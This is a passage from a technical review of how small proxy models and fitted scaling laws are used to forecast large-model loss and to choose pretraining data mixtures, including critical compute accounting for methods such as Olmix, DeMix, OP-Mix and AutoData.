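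The error bars that come with a fit don't solve this problem. The standard intervals assume normally distributed errors and a correct formula, as Bukkapatnam and Karuturi point out in *Conformalized Scaling Laws*. In their simulation, those intervals contained the true loss less often than their stated rate once the forecast went beyond the fitted range.

### How to divide the small runs between sizes

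Some measurements affect the forecast much more than others. If the developer knew the floor, fitting the curve would amount to drawing a straight line through the logarithm of the excess loss, y, plotted against the logarithm of scale, u. The forecast at a target u* is then a weighted sum of the K measurements, and the weight on measurement j, its *leverage*, is

hⱼ = 1/K + (u* − ū)(uⱼ − ū) / Σ(uₖ − ū)²

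where ū is the average of the u's. The table gives the leverage of four model sizes, each twice the one before, for a near target and a distant one.

| Target | 4 million | 8 million | 17 million | 34 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 67 million | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 1.1 billion | −1.7 | −0.4 | 0.9 | 2.2 |

If the excess loss measured at 34 million parameters is 1% too high, the forecast for 1.1 billion will be about 2.2% too high. The same error at 4 million makes the forecast 1.7% too low. Errors at either end of the fitted range change the forecast most, while errors near the middle hardly affect it.

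Lourie and colleagues combine this with their result on tuning, that the gap between the best of M random settings and the true best shrinks as M^(−2/γ), where γ is the effective number of hyperparameters. They minimize the sum of the tuning errors, each multiplied by the size of its leverage, for a fixed amount of compute. If one run at size j costs cⱼ, the best number of runs there is

Mⱼ = (2|hⱼ|Aⱼ / (γⱼ λ cⱼ))^(γⱼ/(γⱼ + 2))

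Aⱼ reflects how widely the losses spread at that size, and the constant λ makes the total match the budget. The formula gives more runs to sizes that have high leverage and whose runs take little compute.

For the near target in the table, this example assumes that each doubling of the model quadruples the compute needed for a run, that random settings give the same range of losses at every size, and that γ is 2 for the two smaller models and 1 for the two larger ones. If the formula assigns 256 runs to the 4-million-parameter model, it assigns about 25 to the 17-million model, 20 to the 34-million model, and none to the 8-million model, which has no leverage. The 20 largest runs use about two thirds of the compute.

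Nobody has tested this allocation yet. It ignores variation between random seeds, although the best of many noisy runs tends to look better than it is. It also treats the floor as known. A team that has to estimate the floor needs measurements that show how the curve bends, so a size in the middle of the range may be useful. In practice, Lourie and colleagues recommend a few widely separated sizes. For the two transformer designs, they fitted the curves to two sizes and used a third to check the forecast.

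### Forecasts published before the full run

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) lists OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 among the early attempts to predict benchmark performance directly from the scale of training. Meta's 2024 report on Llama 3 first predicted the loss on the benchmark task, then used that loss to predict performance.

Marin, a project that develops language models in the open, announces its forecasts before the large run starts. Its Delphi suite contains models trained with 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ operations on a fixed mixture of web text, code and mathematics. At each of several compute budgets, the team trained models of different sizes to find the best one, then fitted a scaling law to the results from the smaller budgets. The largest model has 25 billion parameters and was trained on 600 billion tokens. According to the model card for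 Marin's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the forecast of the largest model's final loss was within 0.2% and used 300 times less compute than the run.

In spring 2026 the team did the same for a model with 129 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active for each token. Liang (2026), in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*, reports a forecast loss of 2.252. The finished model's loss was lower, which still counts as a forecasting error.

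Announcing the forecast in advance matters because fitting a curve involves many choices, and a team that makes them after seeing the large run's loss can get a close match from a poor method. Lourie and colleagues, for instance, dropped the two shortest run lengths because this considerably improved the forecasts for their validation models. To avoid fooling themselves, they kept the largest models for a final test.

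Delphi's forecast is only one result. Even if the method's errors had a standard deviation of 1%, about one forecast in six would be within 0.2% by chance.

The Delphi results also don't test the choice of data, because every model used the same mixture. The regret from choosing one recipe over others can't be calculated from an accurate forecast for that recipe alone.

When a team uses forecasts to choose between two recipes, the errors in both forecasts matter. If the errors are independent and each has a standard deviation of 0.2%, or 0.0045 at a loss of 2.25, the error in the difference between the forecasts has a standard deviation of 0.0064. The team will then almost always choose correctly if the recipes differ by 0.05, but only 78% of the time if they differ by 0.005 and 56% if they differ by 0.001. This is consistent with the result from DataDecide, where fitted curves chose no better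 than a ranking at one model size.

### From loss to benchmark accuracy

Forecasting a benchmark score takes a second curve. Accuracy usually starts at the level of guessing, rises and then flattens out, so developers often use an S-shaped function of the loss L:

accuracy = g + (m − g) / (1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

Here g is the score from guessing, m the highest possible score, L₀ the loss at the midpoint of the rise, and k its steepness.

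Where the curve is steep, a small error in the loss forecast becomes a large error in accuracy, while on the flat part near chance, a real improvement in loss barely changes accuracy. Suppose a test has four answer options, so that g is 25%, and that m is 100% and k is 10. If the full run's loss is at the midpoint, its accuracy is 62.5%. A loss forecast that is 0.05 too low would predict 71.7%, about 9 points too high. In a small model with a loss 0.45 above the midpoint, the same 0.05 improvement raises accuracy only from 25.8% to 26.3%. With 1,000 questions, the standard error is 1.4 points, so the team can't detect the improvement or work out where the steep part begins.

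Accuracy is hard to forecast for skills that small models lack. In the Delphi suite, accuracy stayed near chance in models trained with less than about 10²¹ operations, even where the probabilities they assigned to answers were improving smoothly. Marin therefore forecasts the probabilities first, using the log-probability of each option for multiple-choice tests and bits per byte for tasks where the model writes its own answer. It then converts these forecasts to accuracy using an S-shaped curve fitted to a separate pool of models.

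The separate pool avoids the problem of the small models' lack of signal, but the conversion is right only if a given probability goes with the same accuracy in all the models, including other developers' models that learned from other data. Athey and colleagues' comparability condition for surrogates has the same form. A developer testing an unusual data recipe has particular reason to doubt this assumption.

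In 2024 Gadre and colleagues fitted benchmark results with an exponential function of the validation loss, y = a·exp(cx) + b, which makes the score linear in the transformed loss. Lourie, Hu and Cho re-examined the 46 tasks in that study and found that only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably. On the rest, scores got worse with scale, rose and fell, scattered too much, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then jumped. The tasks came from well-known collections, so the failures weren't confined to obscure tests.

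The 39% depends partly on how researchers set up the tests and which models they chose. Ten of the tasks also appeared in DataDecide, and three of those behaved differently there. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, rose and fell in the first study but followed a clean curve in DataDecide. One difference between the setups was the number of answer options. BoolQ showed a trend in the first study but not in DataDecide, where the models' losses covered too narrow a range to reveal it. Better measurements might therefore make some irregular curves predictable, and a developer has to check each benchmark in their own setup before relying on a forecast.

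*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) attributes forecast errors to two features of the standard method: averaging the loss over all tokens discards information, and no single simple formula fits every task. For example, suppose one model gives the correct token a probability of 1/2 in one place and 1/8 in another, for losses of 1 and 3 bits, while a second model gives it 1/4 in both places, for a loss of 2 bits each time. Both models average 2 bits, but if a benchmark question depends on the second token, the second model is twice as likely to produce it. The paper replaces the formula with a neural network, NeuNeu, which takes in token-level losses and treats the forecast as the continuation of a time series. Such a network can represent irregular curves, but it has to learn them from already-trained models, so an unfamiliar data recipe could mislead it just as it could a fitted S-curve.

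### Equal loss and equal ability

Developers who change only the model can avoid most of this trouble, because models trained on the same corpus tend to have the same abilities when they have the same loss. According to Lourie and colleagues, the corpus determines a curve of ability against loss, and a better design reaches a given point on that curve with less compute. Developers don't need to know the curve's shape, which may be irregular.

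Changing the training data changes the curve that relates average loss to task performance. On a test text that is half prose and half computer code, one data recipe might produce a model with a loss of 2.0 on each half, while a recipe with more code might produce one with a loss of 2.3 on prose and 1.7 on code. Both models average 2.0, but the first will probably do better on questions about a story. When the recipe stays the same, models with the same average loss tend to divide it between prose and code in the same way, so the average is enough to predict task performance.

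The text used to measure loss can change which training recipe looks better. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared models trained on the web corpus C4 with models trained on RedPajama. On HellaSwag, the two groups had the same accuracy at a given loss on C4, but the C4 models looked far better at a given loss on a collection of code in 100 programming languages. On CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, the RedPajama models looked better at a given loss on C4, but the C4 models looked better at a given loss on the code. This is probably because RedPajama contains source code, which helps its models predict code without making them better at conversation. They therefore look weak when compared with C4 models at equal loss on code.

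The models and their benchmark scores were the same in all of these comparisons, so a team that ranks recipes by benchmark scores at a single size would not have noticed a reversal. The problem arises when the team uses loss as a proxy for ability, which is easy to do when forecasting with a scaling law for loss.

Forecasting from fitted curves takes more work in data research than in architecture research. A team testing a new architecture can fit one curve per design, but a team testing a data recipe needs a loss curve for the recipe and a separate accuracy curve for every benchmark it cares about, all fitted to models trained on that recipe. Small models that score near chance add almost no information to the accuracy curves. Lourie and colleagues conclude that small experiments have limited power to predict large-scale results when the data change. This conclusion fits the evidence on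 forecasts of the score itself, but it is too pessimistic about rankings, since small models in DataDecide picked the better of two recipes about 80% of the time.

Before comparing the two transformer designs, they plotted accuracy against loss for models of both kinds and found that all the points lay on a common trend. A data team could use the same check for two data recipes. If the points lie on one curve for a given benchmark, the team can reasonably compare the recipes by loss for that benchmark, at least over the range of the plot. If they form two curves, the recipe with the lower loss may not have the higher accuracy.

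### Extrapolating the best mixture

For mixtures of the same sources, a single law can cover all the candidates, which avoids some of the errors of fitting each recipe separately. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (Dai and Zheng, 2026) derives such a law from an idealized account of learning. Each source contains many skills, from common to rare. The sources share their most common skills, but each rare skill appears in only one source. A model can learn a limited number of skills, and it learns those whose absence would increase its loss the most. Raising the share of mathematics in the training data increases the loss from missing a rare mathematical skill, so the model learns more of these skills and fewer from other sources.

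The loss on source i is then approximately

Lᵢ = cᵢ xᵢ^(−bᵢ) + Aᵢ (D hᵢ)^(−aᵢ) + Eᵢ

where hᵢ is the share of source i in the training data, D is the total number of tokens, and xᵢ is the number of the source's skills that the model has room for. The first term is the loss from skills it never learns. The second is the loss from skills it learns imperfectly because it has seen too few examples. (Dai and Zheng prove a version of this for linear regression, and for language models it is a conjecture that they test by fitting.)

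The two terms favor different mixtures. If only the first mattered, the best training shares would equal the weights the developer gives the sources in the final test. Training divides the model's capacity to minimize the loss weighted by the training shares, so using the test weights as shares would minimize the test-weighted loss. The second term favors larger shares for sources that are harder to learn.

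Suppose two sources count equally in the test, A is three times as large for the first source as for the second, and a is 0.5 for both. The best share for the first source would be 50% if only the first term mattered and 68% if only the second did, so the true optimum lies between the two. Longer training shrinks the second term and moves the optimum toward 50%, while a larger model shrinks the first term and moves it toward 68%. When the model and the run grow together, the direction the optimum moves depends on which term falls faster.

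The best mixture changes with scale for a different reason in Li, Gu and Zhang's capacity-aware law, where losses on different sources fall at different rates as the model grows. Under some older laws, the best mixture cannot change with scale. For example, the additive law, one of Dai and Zheng's baselines, puts the mixture shares in one term and the sizes of the model and the run in others, so the same mixture is best at every scale.

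Dai and Zheng fit their law to runs of a single size. They can do this because changing the mixture has some of the same effects as changing the scale. Halving a source's share in a run of fixed length gives the model half as many examples from that source, as halving the run's length would. Runs with different mixtures therefore provide information about the law's exponents.

They first tested how well the law fits, using the 64 models with 1 billion parameters from the RegMix project that Mao and Du also analyzed. The law's average error on mixtures left out of the fit was 1.5%, against 2.2% for the additive law. For 17 sources, the law has 85 constants, compared with 595 for the additive law. The RegMix method had an error of 6.5%, but the comparison puts it at a disadvantage because it relies on decision trees that need many examples. In Mao and Du's analysis, the same kind of trees ranked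 the mixtures well when trained on 512 small runs.

To test extrapolation, Dai and Zheng's first experiment trained models with 200 million parameters on 25 mixtures of Wikipedia, GitHub code, Stack Exchange questions and answers, and old books. From these runs they predicted the best mixture for a model with 700 million parameters and twice as many tokens, which takes about seven times the compute. The predicted mixture gave a lower loss than both the small model's best mixture and the one predicted by the additive law.

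The second experiment used seven sources and a larger step in scale, from 122 million parameters and 10 billion tokens to 1 billion parameters and 30 billion tokens, or about 25 times the compute. The extrapolated mixture again beat the mixture that was optimal for the small model. It tied with a mixture from the additive law, which had a considerable advantage because the runs used to derive its mixture included models at the target scale.

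Both forecasts succeeded over modest extrapolations, and in both the researchers measured loss on text from the same sources the models trained on. Dai and Zheng leave benchmarks and unfamiliar kinds of text to future work. They also warn that the fit can depend on the starting values used in the search for its constants. The assumption that sources share no rare skills is false for real text, but it seems to add little error. In tests on artificial data, errors stayed low even when 40% of the rare skills belonged to more than one source.

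The law can extrapolate partly because it assumes that each source has a floor Eᵢ that doesn't depend on the mixture. The floors therefore cancel when the developer compares two mixtures, and an error in estimating them doesn't directly affect the choice. The assumption is plausible when the mixtures contain the same sources in different proportions and every source keeps some share. It is much less plausible for a new source or a stricter filter, which can change what a model could learn even with unlimited compute. Recipes A and B in the invented example have floors of 2.00 and 1.90, so no law with a common floor could describe them both.

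## How much compute proxy-based search saves

Papers on data search use "savings" for three comparisons. A search may use less compute than training every candidate recipe at full scale, it may use less than another proxy-based search, or it may find a recipe that lets the final model reach a given score with less training. A method can do well on one comparison and badly on another. DeMix, which averages models trained on single datasets, used about a sixth of the tokens of a rival search, but still four times as many as the final training run.

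### A worked example

Suppose a team repeats DataDecide's comparison of 25 recipes, using 150-million-parameter proxies for a 1-billion-parameter model. By the square law, each proxy run uses 0.15², or 2.25%, of the compute of a full run, a nominal saving of 44 times. Screening all 25 recipes therefore takes as much compute as 0.56 full runs. If the team then trains the three best recipes at full size, the total rises to 3.56 full runs, compared with 25 for training every recipe at full size, so the real saving is sevenfold.

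With k recipes, s proxy runs per recipe, a proxy cost of c full runs, and f finalists, the total is

k · s · c + f

Once the proxies use little compute, the finalists make up most of this total. A proxy with 30 million parameters uses about 1,100 times less compute than the full run, but switching to it only reduces the total from 3.56 runs to 3.02. As long as the team trains three finalists, the saving can't exceed a factor of 25/3, or 8.3.

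Seeds and tuning raise the cost of the search, as the table shows for the 150-million-parameter proxy.

| Proxy runs per recipe | Cost of the proxies, in full runs | Total with three finalists | Saving against 25 full runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 3.56 | 7.0 times |
| 3 (three seeds) | 1.69 | 4.69 | 5.3 times |
| 10 (ten settings) | 5.6 | 8.6 | 2.9 times |
| 30 (ten settings, three seeds each) | 16.9 | 19.9 | 1.3 times |

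Ten settings is realistic because Lourie and colleagues found that small models need a lot of tuning. They also calculate that one run with 1 billion parameters uses as much compute as 64 runs with 134 million. Those 64 runs would cover only two or three settings for each of the 25 recipes. A team that trains its proxies at a tiny learning rate, as Wang and colleagues advise, avoids most of this extra compute.

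The table slightly understates the saving from proxies, because full runs also need multiple seeds and tuning. If the team used three seeds at both sizes, the comparison would be 10.7 runs against 75, and the saving would again be sevenfold.

Few teams would train 25 full models, though. They would more likely do a single run on the recipe they already have, and the search adds compute to that. If a team skips the finalists and directly trains the recipe that did best in the proxy runs, it uses the compute of 1.56 full runs instead of 1. It therefore saves compute only if the new recipe reaches the old one's score in less than 44% of the training. The search is easier to justify for a larger target model. At 7 billion parameters, the same 25 proxies use only 1.1% of the compute of the full run, so a recipe that shortens training by 2% is enough to make up for them.

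### Searching with fewer proxies

DoReMi (2023) and RegMix are two early methods for choosing data mixtures. DoReMi uses one or two proxy runs and adjusts the mixture during training, while RegMix trains many small proxies, each on a fixed mixture. RegMix's 512 proxies would use 0.5% of the compute of a run with 1 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens if each proxy had 1 million parameters. They would use about 8% if each had 15 million, which Chen and colleagues consider closer to the actual size.

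The number of proxies a search needs depends partly on the formula the team fits to the results. Chen and colleagues modeled the loss on each task as a constant plus an exponential function of the sources' shares. They varied the number of sources, m, from 6 to 24 and found that about 3(m + 1) runs were enough to find a mixture close to the best in each test. For RegMix's 17 sources, that would be about 54 runs. The decision trees that RegMix uses still fitted poorly after 118 runs on 24 sources.

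A team that keeps adding and revising datasets has to repeat the search each time. Olmix, the framework by Chen and colleagues, reduces the number of runs each repeat needs by freezing the proportions among the unchanged sources and treating them as a single source. Suppose a mixture contains three sources at 25%, 25% and 50%, and the team adds a fourth. The team then only has to search for the split between the old mixture and the new source. If the best split is 40% old mixture and 60% new source, the full mixture becomes 10%, 10%, 20% and 60%. By the 3(m + 1) rule, adding one dataset to 63 others takes 9 runs this way instead of 195.

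Chen and colleagues tested this on five successive updates that expanded a corpus from 24 sources to 64. They measured how much bits per byte on benchmark answers improved compared with a model trained on the sources in their natural proportions.

| Method | Proxy runs in all | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| New search after every update | 832 | 12.2% |
| Reuse of all unchanged proportions | 216 | 11.6% |
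| Reuse of most unchanged proportions | 272 | 12.0% |
| New search after every update, with fewer proxies | 216 to 272 | 10.8% |

The paper's claim of 74% fewer proxy runs for nearly the same gain comes from the second row. Running a smaller search each time, as in the last row, saves about as many runs and keeps almost nine tenths of the gain, so reuse accounts for the last point or so. The method in the third row keeps a little more of the gain because it recomputes some old proportions that interact with the new data. When code is added, for example, the best share of web pages about software is likely to change.

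Each proxy had 30 million parameters and trained on 3 billion tokens, and the target had 1 billion parameters and trained on 100 billion. By the 6ND formula, training 832 proxies takes 75% of the compute of one target run, and training 216 takes 19%.

Chen and colleagues also claim that their best mixture trained 3.05 times faster, reaching the final loss of the natural proportions after about 20,000 steps instead of 61,000. Including the 272 proxies, the total compute is 0.57 of a full run, so the search would save compute even on a model this small. However, the speedup comes from the best of three seeds. Natural proportions are also easy to beat on tests that include mathematics and code, because the corpus was mostly general web text.

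### Making each proxy cheaper

DeMix, by Li and colleagues, requires no more training to test another mixture once the model for each dataset exists. The "2B" and "8B" labels on proxies in its comparison tables refer to training length in billions of tokens, not model size. Every proxy in the search has 1.7 billion parameters.

DeMix's seven models, trained on 30 billion tokens each, ranked mixtures about as well as 112 separate proxies trained on 12 billion tokens each. Including evaluations, DeMix used compute equivalent to training on about 212 billion tokens, while the separate proxies used 1,344 billion, 6.3 times as many. But the final models of the same size trained on only 50 billion tokens each, so Li and colleagues could have used the search's compute to train four candidate mixtures in full. The search makes more sense for the run they had in mind, since the last stage of their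 training plan alone has 2 trillion tokens.

A search can also use a lot of compute and find nothing useful. Li and colleagues trained a model on each method's chosen mixture, ranked that model among 96 others trained on random mixtures, and averaged its ranks in general knowledge, code and mathematics. The best DeMix mixture had an average rank of 24. RegMix, which trained 112 proxies on 2 billion tokens each, used slightly more compute than DeMix and had an average rank of 38, while a simple mixture that required no search had an average rank of 37.

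OP-Mix replaces DeMix's full models with low-rank adapters trained on the target model. In *Always Learning, Always Mixing*, it matched the perplexity (another way of expressing loss) of MergeMix, which trains full copies of the model, while using up to 14% less compute. That figure includes the final run, which many such figures leave out. For a target with 150 million parameters, the search added about a third to the compute of the final run. The five adapters trained for 5,000 steps each and the target for 50,000, and an adapter step takes about two thirds of the compute of an ordinary one because the frozen parameters need no gradients of their own.

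The paper's two larger savings come mostly from how the model is trained, not from more efficient search. OP-Mix used up to 66% less compute than retraining from scratch each time a new dataset arrived. With five datasets of equal length, retraining takes 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15 units of training, while continuing from the current model takes 5, which saves two thirds whatever mixture the developer uses. The 95% saving comes from using ordinary fine-tuning on an OP-Mix mixture instead of self-distillation, which takes more compute because the model repeatedly generates its own training text.

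The gains also depend on the metric. OP-Mix lowered perplexity by 6.3% compared with training without a chosen mixture, but benchmark accuracy rose by only 0.1 to 0.9 points, depending on the model's size.

### Learning a schedule on a small model

Some methods use the small model to learn how the mixture should change during training. In *Dynamic Proxy-Mixing*, Shihab, Afrin and Sharma (2026) studied models fine-tuned on one subject after another, such as safety, then code, then mathematics. Such models tend to forget earlier subjects unless training replays some of the old data. A small controller network sets how much of each old dataset to replay every 50 steps. It learns by trial and error, and each trial is a complete pass through the sequence of subjects.

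Shihab and colleagues trained the controller on a model with 410 million parameters and then used it, unchanged, on one with 8 billion. The large model's average accuracy was 66.9%, compared with 68.1% for a controller trained directly on the large model and 63.5% for the best method that needed no controller training. When safety training came first, the large model refused 81.2% of harmful requests after learning the later subjects with the transferred controller, compared with 82.5% with the directly trained controller and 74.8% with the other method. The researchers put the total compute at 2.4 times that of a plain run, compared with 121 times for training the controller on the large model, a saving of about fiftyfold.

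These compute figures don't match the paper's description. Both controllers learned from 200 trials. If each trial on the large model is a complete run, the total should be 201 runs rather than 121. The small model has about a twentieth of the parameters and sees the same data, so 200 trials on it should use as much compute as about 10 large runs, but the paper reports 1.4. With both corrections, the saving is still large, at about 18-fold. The compute used for the search can also be spread over several models, since the same controller worked on two other targets with about 7 billion parameters.

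In *Small Models Scout Bottleneck Order for Large-Model Data Control*, Choi, Sung and colleagues (2026) tested RegMix, a competing method, by counting how many tokens a 12-billion-parameter model needed to reach a set standard in each of several skills. With a mixture that RegMix had chosen using 70-million-parameter proxies, the model needed 40.1% fewer tokens than with equal training on every skill. Including the proxy runs reduced the saving to 23.8%.

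The search used about 16% as much compute as a large run, even though the proxies were 170 times smaller, mainly because the large runs were only about 100,000 tokens each. In a long pretraining run, the same search would use a negligible share of the compute, provided it didn't have to grow with the run. More worryingly for developers, as Choi and colleagues put more compute into the search, the chosen mixture kept improving on the small model but did not steadily improve on the large one.

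They also tested AC-ODM, which trains a controller on a proxy much as Dynamic Proxy-Mixing does. With AC-ODM, the large models reached every standard with 216,000 tokens. The researchers' own method, which records the order in which a small model concentrates on its weakest skills and repeats that order on the large one, took 199,000. The difference is small and rests on three seeds. Across eight seeds, their method saved 30.9% on average, with a 95% interval from 4.6% to 50.9%. Comparing total tokens across the eight runs instead gives a saving of 39.4%.

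### Searches run by an AI agent

The methods so far choose proportions or schedules, whereas in AutoData, by Meng and colleagues, an AI agent writes the selection program itself. The agent can use each document's length, topic, format and repetitiveness, and how well a small reference model predicts it. It writes a program that picks 14 million of 553 million documents, checks how well proxies trained on a sample of them perform, and tries again. Three agents, built on GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, each wrote 200 programs to minimize loss and 200 to maximize the average benchmark score.

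Every program written to minimize loss used more than one feature. GPT-5.5's programs usually multiplied several features together and chose documents by comparing them within small random groups, while the other two models' programs mostly added features and set a quota for each kind of document. The winning program for loss still drew a third of its documents purely at random, and the winning program for benchmarks drew half that way.

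Each of the 1,200 programs required four proxy runs of about ten minutes on one GPU, so the whole search took 800 GPU hours. The largest models in the study had ten times as many parameters as the proxies and trained on about 16 times as many documents. One such run therefore takes roughly as much compute as 170 proxy runs, and Meng and colleagues could have tested about 28 programs at the largest size with the compute they used for the search. A search on this scale is worthwhile only if the winning program is later used for much larger models.

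As described earlier, the recipe chosen for its loss beat a random sample in the smaller models but not in the larger ones. The table adds the benchmark results at each size and the loss of the other winning recipe. Positive numbers mean the recipe beat the random sample.

| Parameters | Loss recipe, benchmark score | Benchmark recipe, benchmark score | Benchmark recipe, loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | −0.0004 | +0.0101 | −0.0045 |
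| 286 million | +0.0165 | +0.0027 | +0.0003 |
| 537 million | −0.0094 | −0.0044 | +0.0015 |
| 897 million | +0.0008 | +0.0025 | +0.0012 |
| 1.3 billion | +0.0038 | +0.0118 | −0.0009 |

The benchmark gains are mostly positive, but Meng and colleagues found they weren't statistically significant. In the last column, the benchmark recipe had a clearly higher loss than the random sample at 125 million parameters, so a search guided by loss would have rejected it. But at 537 and 897 million parameters, it had a lower loss than both the random sample and the recipe chosen for its loss.

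The agents may have had little room to improve on their pool, ClimbMix, which had already been carefully filtered and reweighted. Switching to it from an older corpus had cut the time needed to train a GPT-2-class model by 27%. Methods designed by people did worse than the agents on this pool. A RegMix search with 128 proxies produced a mixture that gave a higher loss than a random sample, even at the proxies' own size.

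### The claims side by side

The fourth column gives the compute used by each search, measured in runs of the target model. The figure for Dynamic Proxy-Mixing is published, and the figure for RegMix is the difference between its two published savings. The others are estimates based on parameter and token counts.

| Method | Proxies | Target | Search cost, in target runs | Compared with | Reported result |
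|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmix, reused proportions | 216 with 30 million parameters | 1 billion | 0.19 | 832 proxies | 11.6% gain instead of 12.2% |
| Olmix, best mixture | 272 with 30 million | 1 billion | 0.24 | Natural proportions | Same loss in a third of the steps |
| DeMix | 7 with 1.7 billion | 1.7 billion | 4.2 | 112 trained proxies | Similar rank correlation with a sixth of the tokens |
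| OP-Mix | 5 adapters | 150 to 530 million | 0.2 to 0.3 | MergeMix | Same perplexity with up to 14% less compute |
| Dynamic Proxy-Mixing | 200 trials with 410 million | 8 billion | 1.4 | Same search on the target | 66.9% accuracy instead of 68.1% |
| RegMix, tested by Choi and colleagues | 70 million | 12 billion | 0.16 | Equal training on all skills | 40.1% fewer tokens, or 23.8% with the search |
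| AutoData | 4,800 with 125 million | 1.3 billion | About 28 | Random sample | No lead in loss at full size |

A method with a high number in the fourth column can still be good. Researchers test on small targets because those are the ones they can afford to train, and a search that uses as much compute as four small runs may use only a hundredth as much as a large one. But no developer would use the method for such small targets, so someone has to recalculate the published percentages for the real target.

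### What the accounts leave out

Most of these papers count only the proxy runs from the search that succeeded. A developer also has to set the method up and run the searches that fail. AutoData's winning recipe for loss came from one of six searches, so counting only that search would understate the compute used by a factor of six.

Li and colleagues chose DeMix's settings by comparing its results with those 96 fully trained models, which used 4.8 trillion tokens, about 23 times as many as the search. They decided to train each component model on 30 billion tokens, half of them general text. Reducing the share of general text from a half to a quarter lowered the average rank correlation from 0.79 to 0.67. Another team can copy the settings without repeating that experiment, but it won't know whether they suit its own data.

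Shihab and colleagues likewise advise developers to check that the small and large models forget the same subjects before relying on a controller. This requires running the large model at least once, which would raise their total from 2.4 runs to 3.4 or more.

Evaluation usually takes little compute compared with training. For a DeMix proxy trained on 2 billion tokens, the benchmarks took 0.3 GPU hours and the training took 46. Preparing the data can take much more compute than evaluation. If Meng and colleagues scored every document in the 400-billion-token pool with their half-billion-parameter reference model, that took about 4 × 10²⁰ operations, about a quarter of what all 4,800 proxy runs took together. Later searches can reuse the scores, so it is reasonable to divide the scoring compute among them, but the total should include it, along with the compute used to run the agents.

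Few of the studies ran the full-scale search that proxies are meant to replace. Magnusson and colleagues trained all 25 of their recipes at the target size, and Li and colleagues did the same with their 96 random mixtures. *Always Learning, Always Mixing* includes a sweep of fully trained mixtures for midtraining, but not for pretraining. The Olmix and AutoData experiments compare a few finished recipes at full size, which is enough to show that one beats another but not how much better the best untried recipe would have been.

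### When a wrong choice costs more than the search saves

To set the savings against the risk of a wrong choice, a developer can express regret in compute. Suppose the loss above the floor falls in proportion to C^(−0.15), as in the earlier example of a scaling law. If the chosen recipe leaves that part of the loss higher by a fraction g, the model needs

(1 + g)^(1/0.15)

times as much compute to catch up with the best recipe. For g = 1% that is 7% more, and for g = 5% it is 38% more.

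In the worked example, training two extra finalists takes the compute of two full runs. Counting only this model's compute, the extra runs would save as much as they use only if the recipe ranked first in the proxy runs were about 18% worse by this measure. Testing three finalists at half the target's size takes 0.75 of a full run's compute and is often the better choice, because it can still reveal a recipe whose advantage shrinks with scale.

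Skipping proxy runs can lose more compute than it saves when the final model is large. In the Olmix experiment, reusing all the unchanged proportions avoided 616 proxy runs but reduced the improvement by 0.6 points. If a 12-point improvement is equivalent to training 3.05 times faster, 0.6 points are equivalent to very roughly 6% of a training run's compute. The 616 proxies use 55% as much compute as training a model with 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, so skipping them was sensible at that size. For a model with 7 billion parameters and 1 trillion tokens, they would use only 0.8% of the training compute, so running them would be worthwhile if the gain carried over to that size.

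A proxy's mistake can be converted into an equivalent amount of extra compute only if more training can repair it. A model trained on a slightly worse web mixture can reach the same performance if it trains for longer. But if a proxy leads a developer to drop a safety filter that would have worked, longer training won't fix this and may teach the model more of what the filter was meant to remove.
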